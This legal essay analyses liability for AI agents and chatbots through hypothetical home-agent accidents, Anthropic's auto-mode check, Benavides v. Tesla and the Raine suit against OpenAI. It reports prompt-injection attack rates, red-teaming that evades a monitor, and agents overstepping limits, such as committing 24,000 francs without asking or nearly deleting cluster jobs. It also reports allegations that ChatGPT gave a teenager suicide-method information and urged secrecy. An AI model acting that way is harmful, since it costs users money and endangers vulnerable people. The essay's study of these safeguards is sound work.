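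Narrow permissions are hard to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but a lot of work, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users also tend to widen permissions over time. As of June 2026, nearly half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

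Spending and action limits restrict what an agent can do in one step or one day. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A spending cap would have stopped the agent from making that commitment on its own. If the home agent could send no more than $500 a day to new payees, a forged $10,000 invoice could have cost the owner at most $500 that day.

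Ordinary software can enforce a cap the same way every time, so a cap needs less testing than a safeguard that relies on an AI model's judgment. But a genuine $3,000 bill for an urgent repair has to wait for the owner. A cap also covers only the danger its designer thought of, so a limit on payments does not stop an agent from unlocking the front door.

A hold delays or blocks an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic's automatic check on Claude Code looks at what a user would lose before allowing a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending private data to outsiders. Anthropic reported that the check stopped its own agent from shutting down software across about two thousand units of a computer cluster and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. Such anecdotes show a hold can prevent serious damage, but not how often it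 does.

A one-day hold on the home agent's payments to new payees would give the owner time to notice the forgery, but it would also delay payments to honest tradespeople and would fail if the owner never looked. Holds are a poor fit for the water heater, because a system that holds only irreversible commands would let a scalding temperature setting through. The owner can reverse the setting in seconds, even though a burn cannot be undone.

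### Safeguards that depend on judgment

Confirmation steps depend on the user's attention, which fades as requests multiply. Of 1,053 dangerous commands, Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6 percent, while an automatic check blocked 937, or 89.0 percent. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent.

This result also casts doubt on the calculation above, which treated the 60,000 households that kept approvals on as safe. If they received dangerous requests at the same rate as the others and approved 86.4 percent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, their expected loss would be about $518,000 a year, more than that of the households on automatic approval. Homeowners may do better than the testers because they see fewer requests, but an approval rule would have to work far better than it did in that experiment to count as the safer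 design.

Hand's formula also helps explain why owners stop reading confirmation requests. An owner who spends ten seconds on each of 100 requests a year spends about 17 minutes to avoid an expected loss of $10, and many sensible people would not bother. If the agent asked only about the ten requests that affect the water heater, reading them would take less than two minutes, and the owner would have little excuse for not doing so. Confirmation works best when the deployer requires it only for the few actions that can do serious harm.

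Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Shapira and colleagues saw agents decline some, including one to help send email under a false identity. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to test models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With the automatic check running, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Without it, the average success rate was 0.09 percent, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

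Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts when it had full access and in 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automatic review. The review therefore stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic paid for the test and chose to publish it, and OpenAI had released a new version of the review the week before publication.

Refusals are a weak safeguard in the running example because the agent's actions look ordinary. Owners raise the water temperature and pay new tradespeople for good reasons. If the agent refused whenever such a request might be harmful, it would constantly annoy its owner. If it had refused only obvious abuse, both accidents would still have happened.

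Monitoring uses software, often another AI model, to check actions as the agent proposes them or to look for problems afterward. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The company found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with an automatic check. An AI model graded the sessions, and people who chose the check may have worked differently from those who did not, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

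The check adds some cost and delay and sometimes blocks harmless actions. At Gusto, which uses it, about a tenth of sessions included a block. Yet users of the check on business plans completed about 25 percent more code changes, presumably because they no longer had to approve each step. Again, the two groups of users may differ, but the increase is some evidence that a safer design need not make an agent less useful.

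Account suspension can stop a fraudster whom monitoring has caught, but only after at least one breach, and Anthropic's tests did not measure how much harm it prevents. In a milder version, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Suspension would do little to protect the guest, because an owner who has turned on a setting the deployer supplied does not look like an abuser. Cutting off the account in January could also leave the house without heating.

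### Proving that the alternative would have worked

A plaintiff who relies on an automatic check has to prove how well it works, and published results for Claude Code's check differ widely. A post by Yossi Pik (2026) for a security company cited a 17 percent miss rate that Anthropic had published earlier. The miss rate in the experiment with paid testers was 11 percent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports an outside test in which the check missed 81 percent of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous situations. The tests used different kinds of danger and probably different versions of the check, so none of these figures is definitive, and each side's expert could honestly choose a favorable one.

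The check also keeps changing. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it, Anthropic improved it, and Apollo attacked it again, partly with examples that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On the unseen examples, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but let through about 2 percent of those the old one had stopped. An injured person therefore needs evidence about the version in use on the day of the accident, which the company may have replaced long before trial. The Texas statute, passed in 1993, assumes that a product leaves its maker's control at a definite moment, but an agent that its deployer updates every week has no such moment, or has a new one with each update.

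The same model can also respond differently to the same situation, which affects how much a test proves. By a standard statistical rule, zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. Running 72 scenarios ten times each provides less evidence than running 720 different scenarios once.

A plaintiff also has to show that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented this particular injury. The repeated warning in the calculation prevents a quarter of the scalds. It may well be worth its cost under Hand's formula, but any one victim would probably have been burned anyway. The temperature limit prevents 90 percent, so it passes both tests. The Texas rule is slightly easier to meet, because a design that would have "significantly reduced" the risk is enough.

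A stricter design can also cause harm. The New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a model jury instruction, requires an alternative to be safer overall, not just to have avoided one particular accident. The loader's manufacturer made this kind of argument when it said seat belts would trap the operator. In the home agent's case, Legionella, the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease, can multiply in a tank that is not hot enough.

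Suppose, again with an invented number, that the temperature limit gave each of the 100,000 households an extra 1 in 400,000 chance per year of an infection costing $1 million. That would add $250,000 to the limit's cost of $150,000, for a total of $400,000, which is more than the $360,000 it saves. The guest's lawyer should therefore propose a valve that keeps the tank hot and mixes in cold water before it reaches the tap.

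A valve or a limit in the heater's own controller also helps the guest's case because it works the same way whichever version of the model is running, so the expert witnesses would have much less to dispute.

### The "reasonable agent" standard

Yao proposes that courts avoid much of this dispute by checking whether an agent has certain features. Under the paper's "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent must describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. The agent must also show its sources and its uncertainty when people may rely on its advice, check at sensible points that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep secure records of what it did.

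The standard has practical appeal because a judge can see whether a confirmation step exists without choosing among miss rates of 7, 17 and 81 percent. But a deployer could satisfy it with a confirmation request that most people approve without reading. Yao acknowledges that users may grow used to such requests and that the standard still needs testing in experiments and against court decisions.

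The confirmation requirement also relies mainly on the user's consent. An agent that asked the owner before every change to the water heater would meet it, even if the owner said yes while distracted and the hot water burned the guest. An agent with a fixed, safe maximum temperature and no confirmation step might fail it, although the water could not scald anyone. However, Yao lists spending caps among the ways to enforce confirmation, and a court could treat a temperature limit similarly. The risk-utility test leads to that limit more directly because it measures a design by the injuries it prevents.

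Yao thinks a user who knowingly switches an agent to an automatic mode may have to bear more of the blame, provided the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Even then, the switch does not give the agent blanket permission to take legally consequential actions. A single switch that covers both the water heater and payments to strangers is not very specific. Under this standard, the agent in the forged invoice case would probably have to check with the owner again before paying a large sum to a new payee. The guest made no choice, so the owner's switch should not count as the guest's consent.

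A court could still use Yao's list as evidence without treating it as a complete definition of reasonable care. Mukherjee and Chang come closer to this by proposing that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture, the protections built into it, as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. A missing confirmation step would then count against the deployer, and a fixed temperature limit would count in the deployer's favor even if the agent never asked the owner anything.

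## How responsibility is divided between company and user

If a jury finds that the home agent's design was defective and that its owner was careless, it has to decide how much of the loss the company and the owner should each bear. Jurors usually assign percentages. They have no formula for this, so they consider how unreasonably each party behaved and how strongly that behavior contributed to the injury. In a strict-liability claim, they weigh the owner's carelessness against how much the defect contributed.

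Suppose the guest's damages for the scald are $300,000, and the jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the owner, 30 percent to the deployer and 20 percent to the developer. State law then determines how much each has to pay.

### What the guest can collect

Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share. The guest can collect $150,000 from the owner, $90,000 from the deployer and $60,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the guest can demand the full $300,000 from any one of them, but can't collect more than that in total. A company that pays more than its share can then sue the others for the excess, in a claim for contribution.

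The choice between these rules matters when someone cannot pay their full share. Suppose the owner has no insurance for the accident and can pay only $30,000. Under several liability, the guest receives $30,000 + $90,000 + $60,000 = $180,000 and loses the other $120,000. Under joint and several liability, the guest still receives the full $300,000, and the companies have to cover the owner's $120,000 shortfall. If they split it in proportion to their fault, the deployer pays $162,000 in total and the developer $108,000.

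Supporters of joint and several liability argue that the guest did nothing wrong, so a wrongdoer should bear the risk that another wrongdoer can't pay. Critics argue that a company with 20 percent of the fault can end up paying all the damages, which encourages lawyers to look for a rich defendant who played a small part in the accident.

Many states have compromised. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most cases in 2006. In Texas, a defendant generally owes more than its share only if it is more than 50 percent responsible, so neither company in the example would owe extra. California keeps joint liability for economic losses, such as medical bills and wages, but not for pain and suffering. If $100,000 of the guest's damages were economic and the owner paid nothing, the guest could collect $200,000 from the two companies in California, compared with $150,000 under several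 liability and $300,000 under joint and several liability.

In strict-liability cases, California courts also hold businesses in a defective product's supply chain jointly liable for the full share of the loss that the product caused. If the developer in the example went bankrupt, the deployer would owe the developer's 20 percent as well as its own 30.

In most states, jurors can assign fault to someone who is not a party to the trial. A guest may prefer not to sue an owner who is a friend, or may settle with the owner early, and the companies will then blame the absent owner. Under several liability, each percentage point of fault they shift to the owner saves them a combined $3,000.

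Responsibility is harder to divide when the owner burned the guest on purpose. States disagree about whether jurors may split a loss between a careless company and a person who meant the harm. Some states make a company that should have guarded against the deliberate act pay both shares, because otherwise the company would owe less for failing to prevent a worse act.

### What the owner can collect

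Suppose instead that the owner was the person scalded, with the same damages and percentages. The oldest rule, contributory negligence, denies any recovery to an injured person whose own carelessness contributed to the injury, even if the jury put that person's share at 1 percent. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still apply it to most negligence claims. Maryland does not apply it to strict product liability claims, and in North Carolina the statute on ignored instructions might bar the owner's claim anyway.

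About ten states, including California and New York, use pure comparative fault, under which the court reduces the damages by the injured person's share of the fault. The owner receives $150,000. An owner who was 90 percent at fault would still receive $30,000.

Most states use modified comparative fault, which works the same way up to a threshold and then bars the claim. In some states, such as Georgia and Colorado, injured people recover only if their share of fault is below 50 percent. In others, such as Texas and Illinois, they recover if their share is 50 percent or less. The owner in the example, at exactly 50 percent, would recover in the second group but not the first.

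| Owner's share of fault | Pure comparative fault | Claim fails at 51 percent | Claim fails at 50 percent | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 percent | $153,000 | $153,000 | $153,000 | $0 |
| 50 percent | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 51 percent | $147,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each percentage point of blame costs the owner $3,000 in California. In Texas, moving from 50 to 51 percent costs the owner $150,000. No jury can measure blame that precisely, and lawyers on both sides will spend much of the trial fighting over that one point.

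Most modified states compare the owner's share of fault with the defendants' combined share, which in the example is also 50 percent. In negligence cases, Wisconsin instead compares it with each defendant's share separately. The owner would recover nothing there because 50 percent exceeds both the deployer's 30 and the developer's 20, even though Wisconsin otherwise allows a person with half the fault to recover.

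In *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court ruled on how to divide fault between a manufacturer and a user. Lee Sanchez got out of his pickup to close a gate, leaving the gearshift between Reverse and Park. The truck rolled back and fatally injured him. The jury blamed the transmission's design and Sanchez equally. The court held that users have no duty to look for a defect or guard against one, but that any other carelessness counts against them. Sanchez had not taken the ordinary precautions for parking a truck, several of which were in the owner's manual, so the court halved the compensation. There would have been no compensation if his share of the fault had been one percentage point higher.

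This distinction would matter to the owner of the home agent. An owner who did not notice that the agent had chosen a dangerous temperature could argue that they had only failed to discover the defect. Turning on automatic approval for a water heater, despite an instruction not to, looks more like leaving a truck out of Park.

### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

The decided case closest to the guest's is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a driver ignored a carmaker's instructions and harmed two people who had never received them. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed and distance from the car ahead. The system limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62.

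The driver dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car neither sounded an alarm nor braked. It crossed the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

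Tesla had told McGee how to use its steering function. Before using it for the first time, he had to enable it on the car's touchscreen, where a message told drivers to do so only if they would pay close attention to the road. Each time he switched it on, another message told him to keep his hands on the wheel. About a minute before the crash, the screen indicated that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The owner's manual was also on the touchscreen, but McGee had not read it. It restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver" and warned of injury and death.

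The Tesla driver accepted that he was responsible for driving safely, but he also thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified, as Condon (2025) reported in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*.

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla should have expected drivers like McGee and designed for them. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads that its own manual called unsuitable, including the two-lane road where the crash happened. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, had recommended limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The plaintiffs said General Motors already did this with its Super Cruise system.

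The plaintiffs also attacked the way Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. When a driver ignored repeated prompts, the car shut off the steering function for the rest of the trip, which the parties called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He had learned that he could pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and switch Autopilot on again. He had already had a strikeout on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded all this and did nothing significant to restrict him. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, said Tesla should have locked drivers out for a week after three strikeouts. The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have braked for the hazards it had detected.

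The name "Autopilot" supported both the design claim and the failure-to-warn claim. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, had called the name misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

### Why the case reached a jury

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee was the only cause of the crash. The plaintiffs' experts gave this argument good support by conceding that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. But in June 2025 Bloom ruled that an accident can have several legal causes and that the jury could find two here. The experts had offered evidence that Autopilot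 made drivers complacent and that McGee would probably have been paying more attention with better safeguards.

Bloom's ruling on the warnings is unfavorable to the deployer of the home agent. Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of driving without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was less obvious, especially after the company's public claims about the system. She described the on-screen messages as closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers what to do and did not mention injury or death. A rule that an owner must approve every change to the water heater has the same weakness, because it gives an instruction without mentioning the risk of injury.

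The manual did mention death. In Florida, a person who has not read a warning usually cannot claim that it was badly worded. Bloom let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs had evidence that the electronic manual was hard to use, so Tesla might have been to blame for McGee not reading it.

The plaintiffs lost two claims at this stage. They argued that a mistake in AI software might count as a manufacturing defect, but they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. They also accused Tesla of negligently misrepresenting what Autopilot could do. Bloom dismissed that claim because Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the misrepresentation, and Benavides and Angulo had not. Likewise, an advertisement that exaggerated the home agent's safety would do little to directly help a guest who never saw it, though it might help show that the danger was not obvious.

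### The verdict

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.57 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs and was no longer a defendant. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Condon reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

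The fault percentages reduced only the compensation. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, which a driver's share of the fault does not automatically reduce. Bloom allowed the jury to consider punitive damages partly because federal investigators had warned Tesla about unsuitable roads and there was evidence that it could have fixed the problem. A deployer faces a similar argument if its records show that owners approve everything and it has a temperature limit ready to install.

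Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is a supporting brief of July 9, 2026.

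### The arguments on appeal

Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no vehicle in 2019 could have prevented it, that its system met or exceeded industry standards, and that no other car would have stopped when its driver was telling it to go. It added that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers.

This is a strong answer to the theory about braking but a weaker one to the other two, because keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads or locking out a driver with 23 strikeouts would have taken effect before the emergency began. It is uncertain whether McGee would then have looked for his phone at 62 mph, and the appeal may depend on how much uncertainty the court thinks a jury could resolve.

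*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that the company might have reduced its liability by selling a less advanced car, even if driver assistance saves lives overall. Because the Model S already had Autopilot, the plaintiffs faulted it for lacking a camera that watches drivers and restrictions on where they can use the car. They did not claim that every car needs these features. NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, joined the brief, along with insurers and a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits.

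The incentive argument is serious, since a company pays for the accidents its product helps cause but is not paid for those it prevents. However, a car without Autopilot does not lead its driver to expect help with steering and braking. The brief also states that McGee overrode every safety feature, but both sides had agreed before trial that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree as he approached the intersection.

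The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also warns that jurors may judge a design in hindsight. Florida requires them to judge it by the technology available when the maker produced it, but features that were rare in 2019 may seem ordinary to jurors in 2025. The Chamber argues that makers need not warn of obvious dangers, and it shares the *Hood* court's concern about cluttered labels.

The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Florida law does not allow punitive damages when a maker met industry standards, tried to reduce the danger, and was less to blame than someone else. Its strongest precedent is *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff seek punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system was, in the court's view, state of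 the art. Bloom treated that case as different because it was at an earlier stage and apparently lacked evidence that other makers had avoided the danger.

Even if punitive damages are proper, Florida generally limits them to three times the compensation. Bloom calculated the limit from the full $129 million, which allows the $200 million award. Tesla and its supporters would calculate it from Tesla's own $42.57 million share, for a maximum of $127.71 million. They point out that under Bloom's method, a company with 1 percent of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages. They also argue that the Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of the compensation.

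Tesla would owe about $170 million if the court accepts the lower cap, about $85 million if it accepts the constitutional argument, and $42.57 million without punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the lower cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

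Tesla also contends that the plaintiffs inflamed the jury with statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, and accusations that it had hidden crash data. The complaint about the accusations has become harder to press since October 2025. Electrek reports that the court sanctioned Tesla that month for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after a researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

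### If the driver had sued

The same percentages would have produced a very different result if McGee had been the injured person. In most states a driver with 67 percent of the fault would collect nothing, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. The driver would also lose any punitive damages, because they depend on a successful claim. Florida used pure comparative fault when the *Benavides* suit began, so McGee could have recovered a third of his losses. The state adopted the 51 percent cutoff in 2023, and a driver in his position would receive nothing under the new law.

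Users who break the rules also make less sympathetic plaintiffs. The first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot concerned a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

But a rule-breaker may be able to bring a fraud claim that a bystander cannot. In 2023 a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in California at about 70 mph, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injuring his brother. A federal judge let the plaintiffs pursue a fraud claim based on the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements, because a buyer can say that he relied on them. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). If the deployer had advertised that its agent needed no supervision,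 an injured owner could make the same kind of claim and also argue that trusting the advertisement was not very careless.

### From cars to software agents

McGee's 67 percent share of the blame reflects features of driving that have no equivalent in a home. Drivers need a license, the law requires them to obey stop signs, and nearly everyone understands why. Only the deployer's rules require an owner to read an agent's requests. A jury might therefore blame the owner less than it blamed McGee, especially if the rules did not mention scalding.

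The two cases also differ in timing. McGee had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed, and his foot was on the accelerator. The home agent's owner may have switched on automatic approval weeks earlier and been asleep when the agent chose the temperature. The deployer would answer that the owner had weeks to reconsider, while McGee was distracted for a moment. That argument is stronger if the agent reminded the owner about the setting than if the owner saw it only once, during installation.

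Tesla could also cite an engineering standard that classes Autopilot as a system the driver must supervise at all times. There is no equally settled scale for how closely homeowners should watch an agent, so a deployer would find it harder to argue that it followed the industry's rules. Two federal agencies had investigated Autopilot and criticized its safeguards. The guest would have no such reports, and so would depend more heavily on the deployer's approval records, the nearest counterpart to McGee's strikeouts.

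Tesla made both the car and Autopilot, so the jury had only one company to consider. With the home agent, the jury may have to decide whether the developer's model or the deployer's settings were at fault, and the guest may be unable to tell. Under several liability, a mistake about who was at fault or a bankrupt deployer costs the guest money. Under joint and several liability, the companies have to divide the loss between themselves.

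Assigning percentages of fault also does not help much with the forged invoice. If the economic loss rule limits the owner to a contract claim, most courts will not divide the loss according to fault. The owner could then lose the whole claim for ignoring the approval rule, even if that contributed little to the payment.

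## Lawsuits in which AI companies blame the user

Tesla argued that its driver alone had caused the Key Largo crash, and OpenAI is making a similar argument about people who used ChatGPT. Families who say the chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide have sued the company, as have people attacked by ChatGPT users. Most of these suits are at an early stage, so much of what the public knows about them comes from the parties' allegations and denials. The suits also concern a chatbot, whose answers do harm only if somebody acts on them, so OpenAI can blame the user more easily than a deployer can when its agent sets the water temperature itself.

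### A teenager who broke the terms

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed in October 2025, alleges that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. The parents claim defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

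The design claim is about how ChatGPT responds when a user talks about suicide. The parents allege that it once refused to discuss the subject, that OpenAI instructed it in May 2024 to stay in such conversations and let users feel heard, and that in February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. They propose a safer design in which ChatGPT would end a conversation that turned to suicide methods, alert the parents of minors and check users' ages. They say OpenAI could have done this because ChatGPT already refused some requests involving copyright. The warning claim is that OpenAI did not warn teenagers or their parents that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, or that its safeguards worked less well in long conversations.

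In November 2025, OpenAI responded by denying that ChatGPT had caused the death and blaming Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*). It said its terms did not allow him to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent or to get around its protective measures (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). The terms also forbade using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also relied on a clause that says use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

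OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. He had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

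OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted selected parts of the chats, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. The transcripts matter a great deal to both sides because a count of referrals does not show what ChatGPT wrote before and after each one.

### Where each side is strong

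OpenAI's weakest argument is probably that the use was unforeseeable. It had a written rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm. If the parents are right about its internal instructions, it had also decided how the chatbot should respond when a user raised the subject, so it can hardly say it did not expect such conversations. The age rule weakens the argument in the same way if, as the parents allege, OpenAI did nothing meaningful to check ages. The parents also quote Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died, but he gave it five months after Adam's death, so it is weak evidence of what the company expected beforehand.

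OpenAI can reply that it expected painful conversations but not a death after more than 100 referrals to help. The same dispute about detail would arise over the home agent and the article on bacteria. Even if OpenAI wins that dispute, misuse defeats a strict-liability claim in California only if it was also the sole cause of the harm.

The referrals are OpenAI's best evidence against the warning claim, but they may help the parents' design claim. The parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that no safeguard ended a conversation or notified anyone. If both sides' counts are right and cover the same conversations, ChatGPT referred him to help at least once for every four flagged messages and continued the conversations. Under the reasoning in *Uniroyal*, referrals that repeatedly fail are a reason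 to look for a safer design.

OpenAI's lawyers will probably question those flags, because the software was highly confident about only 6 percent of them. The parents also cite the software's accuracy of up to 99.8 percent, but that figure means little by itself. Most messages have nothing to do with self-harm, so software that never flagged anything would also be right nearly all the time.

It is also unclear whether ending the conversation would be safer. A person in crisis who is refused may feel abandoned or turn to a service with no safeguards. The parents cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. This is closer to improving the referral than to ending the conversation. A jury could still find it reasonable for ChatGPT to keep talking about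 a user's feelings but unreasonable for it to discuss suicide methods, and the parents need only the second finding.

After the suit began, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Courts usually exclude evidence of such later precautions, but in 1974 the California Supreme Court held that the state's rule against this evidence does not apply to strict product liability. If ChatGPT counts as a product, jurors may hear about the controls, which would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have built them earlier.

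OpenAI's strongest argument is about causation. It can point out that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Under California law, however, his parents need to show only that a defect in the chatbot was a substantial factor, not the only cause. They allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that his messages about self-harm increased tenfold after the February change. A worsening illness could produce the same pattern without any change to the chatbot.

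One passage in the parents' complaint also dates the removal of the refusal rule to May 2024, while another dates it to February 2025. If the earlier date is right, Adam began using ChatGPT after the rule was removed, so his chats cannot show what difference the rule made.

Both sides can cite older California cases. In 1960 a state appeals court held that a negligent defendant is usually not liable for a suicide if the person could still control the impulse, but can be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that took away that control. In 1988 the California Supreme Court held that a church's pastors, who were not therapists, had no duty to get professional help for a suicidal young man they had counseled. OpenAI could argue that it owed Adam no more than the pastors owed that young man. Adam's parents would answer that they allege more than a failure to rescue, because they claim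 ChatGPT made his condition worse and helped him plan his suicide.

The broken terms will probably matter less than OpenAI suggests in its filing. A minor can generally cancel a contract in California, and a clause that puts all the risk on the user is unlikely to defeat a claim over a death. OpenAI also argued that Adam's conduct contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". If jurors reject the defense that would clear OpenAI entirely, they could still reduce the damages by his share of the fault. They would have to compare his conduct with that of a careful 16-year-old, not a careful adult, and some may think that a suicidal teenager who breaks a rule against suicide is hardly being careless.

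### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy placed *Raine* and eleven similar cases in one coordinated proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Seven plaintiffs had asked for the coordination, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Four represent relatives who died, and three are suing over harm to themselves. They allege that ChatGPT fostered dependence, and their lawyers argue that chatbots like it can reinforce delusions.

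OpenAI supported the request, while Adam's father and the plaintiff in a murder case opposed it. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site. He also paused all twelve cases, including any arguments over whether the claims were legally sound, until a coordination judge took over. The order left open whether ChatGPT is a product and whether misuse is a defense. OpenAI has since said that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court they intended to file a number of new cases.

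Coordinating the cases before one judge suits the plaintiffs' design claims better than it suits OpenAI's defenses. The petitioners' lawyers wrote that they expected the same defenses in every case, and that judge can rule once on free speech or on whether a chatbot is a product. But a misuse defense depends on what each user typed, what help they were offered, and how ill they already were. Jurors will probably have to consider those facts one user at a time, as jurors did in the first of the Los Angeles social media trials.

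### When a crime ends the seller's responsibility

A company can more easily blame the user if the user meant to hurt somebody. In 1993 terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center, killing six people. The center's owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued makers of fertilizer ingredients used in the bomb, arguing that they could have made their products harder to turn into explosives.

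In *Port Authority v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states upheld the dismissal of the Port Authority's suit against the fertilizer makers. It held that the companies had no duty to guard against a criminal use so far from the products' purpose. It also held that the products were not defective when they left the factories, because the bombers had later turned them into something else, and that the bombing was a superseding cause. The Port Authority had pointed to earlier fertilizer bombs, but the judges thought these too few and scattered to make this attack more than a theoretical possibility.

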